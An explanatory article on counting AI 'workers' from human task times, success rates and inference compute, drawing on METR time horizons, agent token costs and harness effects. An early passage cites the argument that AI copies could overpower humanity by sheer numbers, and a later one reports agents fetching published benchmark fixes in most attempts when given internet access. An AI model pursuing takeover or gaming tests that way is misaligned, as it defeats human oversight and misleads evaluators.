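# Counting AI workers by the tasks they complete per unit of inference compute

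## What it means to count AI workers by completed tasks

Companies that develop artificial intelligence own or rent large stocks of specialised chips. Researchers sometimes express such a stock as a workforce, meaning the number of people whose work AI systems could do on those chips. Counting by completed tasks is one way to calculate that number from the time a person takes to finish a certain kind of task, the computing an AI system uses to finish the same kind of task, and the amount of computing available.

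OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had the use of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing that year went to running models rather than to research and training. An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* measures that power by each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second.

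In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a post for Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) give an economic reason for expressing AI chips as a number of workers. They start from the argument that labour limits economic growth. The human population can't double in a year, but the number of AI chips can. If AI could fully substitute for human workers, the workforce and the economy could therefore grow many times faster than they do today. How far off that is depends partly on how many workers the existing chips amount to. Their speculative estimate for OpenAI was about 7 million, for tasks that AI could already do.

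The number also matters to people who worry that AI could overpower humanity. Holden Karnofsky's essay on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI systems could do so through their numbers, without being cleverer than people. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, the equivalent of 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly appeals to numbers and speed in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks the reader to imagine a national security adviser who learns of a new country of 50 million geniuses, able to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours.

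Even without a takeover or a growth explosion, the number of AI workers would matter. *Counting AGIs*, a post about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can), points out that if such systems were expensive to run, the world would look much the same just after their invention. A hundred million of them, each as productive as a typical American worker, would come close to doubling the US workforce.

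### Compute, tokens and agents

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained AI model. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) for every parameter the model uses. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In its post on digital workers, Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, used between 50 and 300 billion parameters at a time, which comes to 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Analysts measure inference compute in operations, tokens, hours of chip time or dollars, depending on what they can observe.

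Most of the work that people want to count takes more than one reply from a model, so it requires an agent. An agent is an AI model set up to work on a task over many steps without step-by-step human direction, using tools such as a web browser, a memory or the controls of a computer. The software that supplies these tools and manages the steps is the harness. Many sources, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it a "scaffold". *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, uses the two words interchangeably for every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than the model.

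The harness matters to a count because it changes how much the model computes. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared several harnesses for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in game and maze environments. One harness, which had the agent stop and report its difficulties before continuing, used more tokens, weighted by cost, than the plain harness in every comparison. The extra tokens are partly a result of success and not only a cause of it, because agents that do better get further into a game and keep using tokens. An estimate of the compute a model needs for a task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

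### Three routes from chips to workers

One way to convert a company's computing power into a number of workers is to divide it by an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. Carlsmith relied most on a method that counts the signals passing through synapses, the junctions between neurons. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, and modelling the effect of a signal at one synapse takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. The Epoch AI post put OpenAI's inference hardware at about 10^25 operations a day, which at 10^15 per second is equivalent to about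 100,000 brains running without a break. Across Carlsmith's whole range, the same hardware is equivalent to anywhere from about 1,000 to more than 10 million brains. Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies comes from a similar calculation. Dividing the 10^30 operations needed to train the system by the 10^14 per second needed to run it gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years.

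This approach assumes that an AI worker needs about as much computation as a brain and that software exists that uses it well. Carlsmith was careful not to call the figure an equivalence, and compared the question to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge. The difficulty is a practical one because existing AI models may use far more or far less computation on a given task than a brain does, and neuroscience can't establish which.

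A second way to convert AI output into workers is to count tokens. Denain and colleagues adopted a figure of around 380 words a minute for the speed of human thought, which makes about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. They estimated that GPT-5 was producing some 19 trillion tokens a day, equivalent to 80 million workers. *Counting AGIs* retraces a similar, earlier calculation for GPT-4 by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. The chips that trained the model could generate about 3 million tokens a second, which at ten tokens a second per person came to 300,000 workers.

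This comparison assumes that a token from the model does as much as a token of human thought, which Denain and colleagues themselves doubted. GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest, but on other work it may need more. The human token count is also partly a guess about what thinking consists of. If an engineer studies a diagram for ten minutes and then sees the fault, it is hard to say how many words that took.

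Counting by tasks avoids both problems by comparing results. Researchers take a task that people complete in a known time, give it to an agent, and record how much compute the agent uses. Suppose an engineer takes two hours to fix a program, and an agent fixes it equally well using half an hour of one chip's time. That half-hour of chip time has done two hours of human work. The calculation doesn't require estimating the brain's computing power or converting tokens into thoughts.

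The measurements this count needs already exist for some kinds of work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has timed people on software tasks and run agents on the same ones. According to the Epoch AI post, GPT-5 typically spent 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a METR task that takes a person an hour, so the 19 trillion tokens a day would amount to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Other studies record costs in dollars. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents built on two models that are now well out of date cost $0.94 and $2.39. Those averages cover all the tasks in the study, and the agents' work was not yet good enough to replace the people's, so they don't compare the costs of equal results.

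The task-based route assumes that the agent's result is as good as the person's, that the recorded human time is fair, and that the measured tasks resemble the work the count is supposed to describe. It also counts only work that existing agents can do. If agents fail at a task every time, the count for that task is zero, however many chips there are. A brain-based estimate, by contrast, assigns the same number of workers to a stock of chips whether or not any existing model can do the job.

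### The counting formula

Write C for the inference compute available per day and c for the compute an agent spends on one attempt at a task. Dividing C by c gives the number of attempts the chips can run in a day. Only some attempts succeed. Multiplying by the success rate p leaves the completions, the attempts whose results pass as correct. Each completion stands for h hours of human task time, and a person works H hours a day, so the number of human-equivalent workers is

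N = (C × p × h) / (c × H)

In a hypothetical example, a company has 10,000 chip-hours a day for agents, about what 417 chips supply when they run continuously.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Inference compute per day | 10,000 chip-hours |
| c | Compute per attempt | 0.5 chip-hours |
| p | Success rate | 80% |
| h | Human task time | 2 hours |
| H | Human working day | 8 hours |

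The chips can run 20,000 attempts a day, of which 16,000 end in a completed task. A person would need two hours for each completed task, so the total is equivalent to 32,000 hours of human work, or the daily output of 4,000 people.

By the same inputs, the company uses 10,000 chip-hours to get 32,000 hours of human work, or about 0.31 chip-hours for each hour of work. Real estimates can be similar. *Compute as People*, by the pseudonymous writer caseymilkweed, used published costs of agent runs to estimate that about half an hour on an H100 was worth an hour of expert human labour, on the subset of tasks that models of the time could already do. At that rate, the invented company would have 2,500 workers. However, the estimate is based on token prices, which include the seller's margin as well as the cost of the chips.

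N is a rate of output, not the number of copies of the model that are running. If each attempt in the example takes fifteen minutes, about 208 agents are at work at any moment. If each takes three hours because the chips are serving more agents at once, about 2,500 are. The company gets 4,000 workers' output in both cases. Karnofsky and Amodei, by contrast, refer to copies, so a reader also needs to know the copies' speed to work out how much they would get done. Amodei puts that speed at 10 to 100 times that of a human.

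The figure also doesn't transfer from one kind of work to another, because p, h and c all come from the same set of tasks. The example describes 16,000 separate two-hour jobs, which is little guide to projects that take a person a full day, even though four of the jobs add up to eight hours. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post that estimates how much electricity an AI workforce would use, argues that a single eight-hour task may need more context, planning, checking and backtracking than eight one-hour tasks, so token use can rise faster than task length. The post adds that human-sized units may not suit AI at all, since AI systems can be copied, specialised and combined in ways that staff cannot. Still, it uses the human workday to roughly connect forecasts about labour with forecasts about computing.

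Since the formula only multiplies and divides, errors in its inputs compound. If the example's success rate and human task time were halved and its compute per attempt doubled, the estimate would fall from 4,000 workers to 500. Errors of that size are realistic. The energy post first assumed about 140 million tokens for a workday's worth of AI output, then cut its central estimate to around 10 million after a reader pointed out data from agents in commercial use.

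Each input can be wrong for different reasons. Human task time depends on who did the timed work and how well they knew the material. The time horizons often reported in AI news measure how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long the agent runs. The compute per attempt varies with the model, the harness and the budget. The success rate depends on who judges the result and how strictly, and retries after a failure also use compute.

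Available compute is harder to measure than it looks because chips do not yield a fixed amount of AI work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled one large model running on all of Nvidia's newest generation of chips. The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each came with 128,000, a length the analysis uses to represent some agent work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 also report that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity rose only 2.6-fold. An analyst who measures C in chips and c in tokens therefore has to convert between them for the conditions in which the agents will run.

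## How long the task takes a person

In the counting formula, h is the time a person needs to finish the task, and the number of workers, N, is proportional to h. Epoch AI's task-based count for OpenAI used human times from METR, which has collected more than 2,500 hours of timed attempts by people. The way METR turns those attempts into one number per task therefore directly affects the worker count.

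### Timing people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method, which uses 170 tasks from three suites. Sixty-six tasks, all from one suite, are single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably holds a password. Another 97, from HCAST, cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take people from a minute to around 30 hours. The other seven, from RE-Bench, are problems in machine-learning research, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. Every task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result, and a person can do it without knowing about a larger project.

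METR pays professionals in these fields to attempt the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the times for the successful ones.

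The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result, and it suits METR's scale because METR compares tasks by ratios. Counting workers, however, requires adding up hours. A firm that employed both engineers would pay for five hours of work and get two completed tasks, an average of two and a half hours per task. In this case, using the geometric mean makes N a fifth too low.

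Discarding failures also tends to lower h. On the HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues used 558 human attempts, of which 286 succeeded. If the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded, the recorded times come disproportionately from quicker workers. Discarding failures also leaves out the hours people spend on them, whereas an agent's failed attempts use compute and reduce N through the success rate. Suppose one engineer finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after three. The recorded time is two hours, but an employer would have paid for five hours to get one completion. Using five hours as h would make N two and a half times as large.

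Using people who are new to a project pushes h the other way. METR believes its times probably overestimate how long an expert takes, because its contractors have much less context than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on a small set of issues in METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the code's maintainers did.

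With a range that wide, N depends heavily on whose time the analyst measures. The invented company in the previous section had 4,000 human-equivalent workers on two-hour tasks. If those two hours are a contractor's time, and a maintainer would work 5 to 18 times faster, the company has the output of 4,000 newly hired freelancers but only about 220 to 800 established staff. Either number can be correct, as long as the analyst states which people it refers to. The range comes from a few issues at one organisation, so it may not hold for other kinds of work.

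For some tasks METR has no reliable human time, usually because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own quality checks. Nguyen and Fithian found that this applies to 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR released in January 2026. The estimates are most common for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) avoids the problem by using only the 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks whose length comes from human attempts, but this leaves out most of the long ones.

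Timing four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of professional time, and some of the attempts would fail. Estimating the time avoids this work, but estimates can be wrong by different amounts at different lengths. Kwa and colleagues suspected this when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software issues with estimated human times. AI progress looked even faster there than on METR's own tasks, possibly because the estimates were too low for the easier issues. METR's January 2026 release also changed the human times of 26 tasks. A count based on day-long tasks therefore depends mainly on somebody's judgment of how long those tasks take, and completing one adds more to N than completing any shorter task does.

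### The 50% time horizon

METR also uses human task time as a measure of difficulty. It runs an agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human task time. In its original form the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task and t is the human task time. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. α is higher for more capable agents, and β is how much the log odds fall each time t doubles. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The log odds are then zero, so log₂(t) equals α/β.

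For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's first report on GPT-5, which put the 50% point at 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% point at 25 minutes. These two points determine the curve. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, whose natural logarithm is 1.39. Between 25 and 137 minutes, human task time doubles about 2.45 times while the log odds fall from 1.39 to zero. β is therefore about 0.565, and α is about 4.01 when t is in minutes. Putting other values of t into the formula gives the success rates below, shown next to tasks of that length from METR's suites.

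| Example task | Human task time | Success rate on the GPT-5 curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | Over 99% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 90% |
| Write a script that converts data between formats | 56 minutes | 67% |
| Speed up a trading simulation with custom graphics-chip code | 8 hours | 26% |

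The rates apply to tasks of each length in general. GPT-5 may always complete one two-hour task and always fail another.

An agent with an eight-hour horizon may run for less than eight hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. Agents often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

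METR would class a set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. The thousand problems still count towards N. If agents solve all of them in a day, they have done 1,000 hours of human work, the daily output of 125 people.

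### What the horizon adds to the count

The fitted curve gives p for tasks of a given length. The invented company assumed an 80% success rate on two-hour tasks, but the GPT-5 curve gives 53%, which would reduce the company's 4,000 workers to about 2,600 if nothing else changed.

An analyst can also use the curve to decide which tasks to include. If the count covers only tasks on which the agent succeeds at least half the time, GPT-5's limit is 2 hours 17 minutes. If the standard is 80%, the limit is 25 minutes, which excludes most of what a software engineer would call a project. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap across the models they tested, with 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. Neither cutoff suits every firm, because one that can easily check results and discard the bad ones can tolerate a lower success rate.

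The number of workers can't be calculated from the horizon alone, because the curve doesn't include the compute available or the compute used per attempt. If two agents had the same horizon but one used ten times as much compute on each task, that agent would do a tenth as much work on the same chips. A new model could have a longer horizon and yield fewer workers if it used sufficiently more compute per attempt.

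An analyst also needs to read the curve at the right human time, which may differ from the h in the formula. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on METR's internal issues, the results matched the horizons from the main suites only if the issues were measured in contractors' time. If a maintainer fixes an issue in 20 minutes, a contractor, taking 5 to 18 times as long, would need between 100 minutes and six hours. The GPT-5 curve gives success rates from 56% down to 31% over that range, compared with 83% at 20 minutes. To work out how many maintainers the agents are worth, the analyst should take the success rate p from the contractor's time and h from the maintainer's. Using the maintainer's time for both would make the agents look too reliable, and using the contractor's time for both would credit them with hours that no maintainer would have spent.

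### How far the measurements reach

The January 2026 release shows how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and moved its tests to new software. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributed most of the changes to the new set of tasks and to random variation between runs. If the slope of GPT-5's curve stayed the same, the longer horizon would raise its success rate on two-hour tasks from 53% to 62%, which would increase the worker count by about a sixth.

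Longer tasks made the estimates for the best models more precise, but only temporarily. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and their human times were more often guesses. METR can place an agent on the scale only if the agent fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest ones in the suite. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

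| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | Cotra |

METR's own values in the table date from January 2026, before it corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. On 8 May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

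METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and models remained weaker at work requiring judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

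Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year. Between 2019 and 2025 the doubling time was about seven months, or a little over threefold a year. METR's estimates of the recent doubling time had already been getting shorter. In the January 2026 release, it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The estimates also depend on the tasks used, since the older suite had given 165 and 109 days for the same periods.

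A tenfold longer horizon extends the count to tasks that agents used to fail, such as a week-long software project, and raises the success rate p on long tasks that they sometimes completed. It adds almost nothing on short tasks, where p was already close to 100%, so it does not imply ten times as many workers. Whether N goes up or down on the newly included tasks depends on how much compute the agents need to finish them.

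### Two reanalyses

METR based its original curve on the assumption that each doubling of human task time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They inferred each task's difficulty from which AIs had solved it, then fitted a flexible curve between difficulty and human task time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

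On all twelve measures Nguyen and Fithian used, the flexible curve predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than a straight line did. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are now old models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

On the flat stretch, an agent succeeds about as often on a half-hour task as on a two-minute one, but each half-hour completion counts for fifteen times as much human task time. N will therefore be much higher if the analyst chooses tasks from the upper end of the range, unless compute per attempt rises in proportion. Cutoffs are also less stable on the flat stretch. An agent whose 50% horizon moves from 4 to 15 minutes has improved only slightly at tasks of any length, but a count that stops at the horizon would then include tasks nearly four times as long. GPT-5's 80% point,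 at 25 minutes, is also on the flat stretch, so a small change in its measured success rate could move that point a long way.

The 228-task suite ended at around 30 hours, and the relationship may have other flat or steep stretches among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect it to stay roughly straight there, so an analyst who extends an old curve to month-long projects is guessing at p. The relationship can also be much weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried the same method on video-understanding tasks, it found a low correlation between human time and AI success, so in that field human task time is a poor guide to which tasks an agent can do.

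The other reanalysis concerns the human times. METR's fit treats each one as exact, even when it comes from a few people or an expert's guess. In a late November post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how uncertainty in these times affects the horizons. Random error widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

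The trend varied much less than the levels. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that stretches all human times by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and correcting them could change the doubling time as well. The same bias would make a count of AI workers based on long tasks too low.

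How much these errors change N depends on where the analyst gets the inputs. Suppose human task time, success rate and compute per attempt all come from METR's tasks. A timing error then changes only h, because the agents' runs and results stay the same, and N changes by the same factor as h. If failed attempts raise h by the same 28–47% as the horizons, the invented company's 4,000 workers become 5,100 to 5,900. A systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction gives about 1,700 to 9,200 workers. The same error widens Epoch AI's range for OpenAI from 2.4–24 million workers to roughly 1–55 million.

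The effect is smaller if the analyst times people on a separate set of two-hour tasks and uses METR's curve only to look up the success rate. Dividing or multiplying GPT-5's original horizon by 2.3, with the slope unchanged, changes p from 53% to 36% or 69%. The company would then have between 1,800 and 3,400 workers, with a central estimate of 2,600. That range assumes that the analyst's own timings are right and that the people timed had about as much context as METR's contractors.

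## How much compute an agent spends on the task

Hardly anyone outside the AI companies can directly measure c, the compute an agent uses per attempt. Analysts instead estimate it from the agent's token count or the price of the run, but neither converts easily into chip time.

### One run, step by step

An agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model its instructions, a description of the tools and the task. The model replies, usually with a tool call, such as a command to open a file or run a test. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back for the next step. The model has only what the harness sends it, so the harness has to resend earlier text at every step.

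*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces a 31-step run in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a fault in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. In the first step the agent planned the repair, and most of the cost was for output, the tokens the model wrote. In step 10 it read a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the fault, so most of the cost was for new input. It ran tests in steps 23 and 28 and summarised the fix in step 31. The cost of rereading the conversation rose steadily, with spikes when the agent opened files, ran tests or wrote scripts.

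The bill for such a run lists up to four kinds of token. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, gave the prices below for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

| Kind of token | What the chips do | Price per million |
|---|---|---|
| New input | Process text for the first time | $10 |
| Cache write | Process new text and store the results | $12.50 |
| Cache read | Reuse the stored results | $1 |
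| Output | Write the reply, and any reasoning before it, one token at a time | $50 |

Caching means the provider doesn't have to process the whole conversation again at every step. The earlier text still uses compute, though, because the model reads the stored results for the entire conversation each time it writes a token.

Cache reads make up nearly all the tokens in agent work. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze et al., 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of 993 million tokens, 94.8% were cache reads and 0.4% were output, or 260 cached tokens read for each token written. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova et al., 2026) found a similar imbalance among 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains, where the median call to an agent's model sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

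An analyst can therefore infer little about compute from a total token count without knowing how much work a cached token takes. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated the energy for a typical request in their data, with 804 new input tokens, 153,355 cached tokens and 389 output tokens. Their estimate was 0.66 watt-hours if cached tokens used no energy, 30.1 if they used as much as new ones, and 11.5 if they used only the energy needed to consult the stored results. Nobody has checked the model behind these figures against metered energy for such long conversations, so the 11.5 figure is uncertain too.

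### Why the same task can cost several times more

The harness determines how much text the model rereads. Suppose the first call contains S tokens and each step adds g more. Over n steps, if the harness never shortens the conversation, the total input is

nS + g × n(n − 1)/2

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured token use by GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, on difficult software issues. In Claude Code, the first call had about 17,100 tokens and each step added 937. In mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single tool, the figures were about 1,400 and 648. A 100-step run would therefore use about 6.4 million input tokens in Claude Code and 3.3 million in mini-SWE-agent. The measured costs differed by a similar factor, at 1.81 yuan per attempt in Claude Code and 0.97 in mini-SWE-agent. The input from the tokens added at each step grows with the square of the number of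 steps, so a 200-step run would use three and a half to four times as much input as a 100-step run.

The harness affects how many steps the model takes, so total token use doesn't depend only on the size of the first prompt. With another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens. Across the five models that Liu and Han priced, the gap between the cheapest and most expensive of three harnesses ranged from under 10% to a factor of four, usually with no detectable difference in success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between harnesses, partly because one of them made extra calls in which the agent did nothing.

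The compute spent on a task also depends on how much the model reasons before it acts, which many models let the user choose. More reasoning means more output, which is billed at the highest rate. Artificial Analysis lists five reasoning settings for GPT-6 Astra, with the cheapest at $0.82 per task on its general index and the most expensive at up to four times that.

Token limits can raise or lower the compute an agent spends on a task. When a conversation approaches the model's maximum length, some harnesses replace it with a summary, so later steps use less compute. Starting a new conversation for each task has a similar effect, and Vartziotis and colleagues estimated that it would have cut their engineer's energy use by about 60%. But an agent that loses text it needs has to find it again. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results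 raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing. A limit can also end the attempt. Liu and Han found that one harness, OpenCode, did not let a model continue a reply that had reached the maximum length. With one model this ended 34 attempts, of which 33 failed, so the limit lowered both c and the success rate.

c varies from run to run even when everything else is held fixed. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 software issues. The most expensive run of a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), one eleven-cent trial run of a new task cut the typical error in predicting later spending from 161% to 36%.

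Human task time is a poor substitute for such a trial. In the data from Bai and colleagues, for 11.1% of the issues that experts expected to take a person over an hour, agents used fewer tokens than they did on the average issue expected to take under 15 minutes. An analyst who takes h from one set of tasks and c from another could therefore be far off, even if a typical task in each set takes a person an hour.

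### What a task costs in dollars

Wijk and colleagues, who introduced RE-Bench in 2024, gave agents eight hours on each of its machine-learning research problems. An average run used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens and cost about $123, under 7% of the roughly $1,855 cost of a human expert for the same eight hours. This comparison overstates the agents' cost advantage, because the experts still did somewhat better work in that time.

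Kwa and colleagues at METR made a similar comparison in March 2025. They priced human labour at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 hours. More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than 10% of what the engineer would have earned on the same task, or less than about $14 for each hour the engineer would have worked. The comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs. The researchers took the low costs as a sign that agents could use much more compute and still compete with people on price.

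Those agents are long out of date. More recently, Liu and Han ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the 45 issues in SWE-bench Verified that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour. The agent solved 36 to 38 of them, and an attempt cost $0.39 to $0.42 on average, depending on the harness. That is cheap compared with paying a person for even one hour.

The result needs some caution because the issues come from public projects whose fixes are online. In early runs with internet access, agents built on DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han removed that access for the runs they reported. The models may still have learned some of the fixes in training. Recalling a solution takes less compute than working one out, so c may be higher on an employer's private code.

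Artificial Analysis publishes costs for many more models. Its Intelligence Index combines several tests of general ability. The figures below date from July 2026.

| Model | Developer | Average cost per index task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.21 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $2.03 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $2.75 |

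Artificial Analysis (2026) defined these costs in June as the total cost divided by the number of tasks, whether or not the model got them right. They are costs per attempt, as c requires, but converting them into a number of workers also requires human times for the same tasks. Most of the tasks are probably much shorter than those in RE-Bench, since GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 15,000 output tokens per task, while the 2024 agents wrote 499,000 per run. The September release of Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a cost of $10.85 per task for that model, but the index has changed since July, so we can't infer much about the model from the increase.

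For long coding tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every harness. These figures already include the tokens spent on failed attempts, so using them as c and then multiplying by the success rate would count the failures twice.

### From dollars to chip-hours

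The simplest way to convert a price into compute is to calculate how much chip time the same money would rent. Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour. The RE-Bench figure of $15 per human hour would then rent five chip-hours. The invented company from the first section, with 10,000 chip-hours a day, could do 2,000 hours of human work a day, the output of 250 people. If the rental price were $2, the same $15 would rent 7.5 chip-hours, and the estimate would fall to 167 people even though the company's chips and agents hadn't changed.

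The $15 is also a retail price, and only part of it pays for chips. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT models sell at a 50% gross margin, so half the price covers the cost of serving them. Counting only that half, at the $3 rental price, would cut the compute to 2.5 chip-hours per human hour and double the company's workforce to 500. Epoch AI believes Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 sells at close to cost, so applying one margin to every model would be wrong.

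Caching discounts distort the comparison further. Artificial Analysis lists the same prices for new input and output for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but a cache discount of 90% for GPT-6 Astra and 98% for Claude Fable 5.1. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* draws on recorded Claude Code sessions in which the median request had 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Without caching, such a request would cost $1.44 with either model. If all the input came from the cache, it would cost about 16 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 5 cents with Claude Fable 5.1. This threefold gap reflects the companies' pricing and needn't correspond to any difference in chip time.

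Providers also sell batch processing, commonly at half price, to customers who can wait for their results. A batch job may use as many operations as an urgent one, but it can run when the chips would otherwise be idle. Ordinary prices have to cover the cost of chips that are kept for the busiest hours and partly unused the rest of the time. An analyst who wants to know what a stock of chips could do at full load should leave that idle time out of c.

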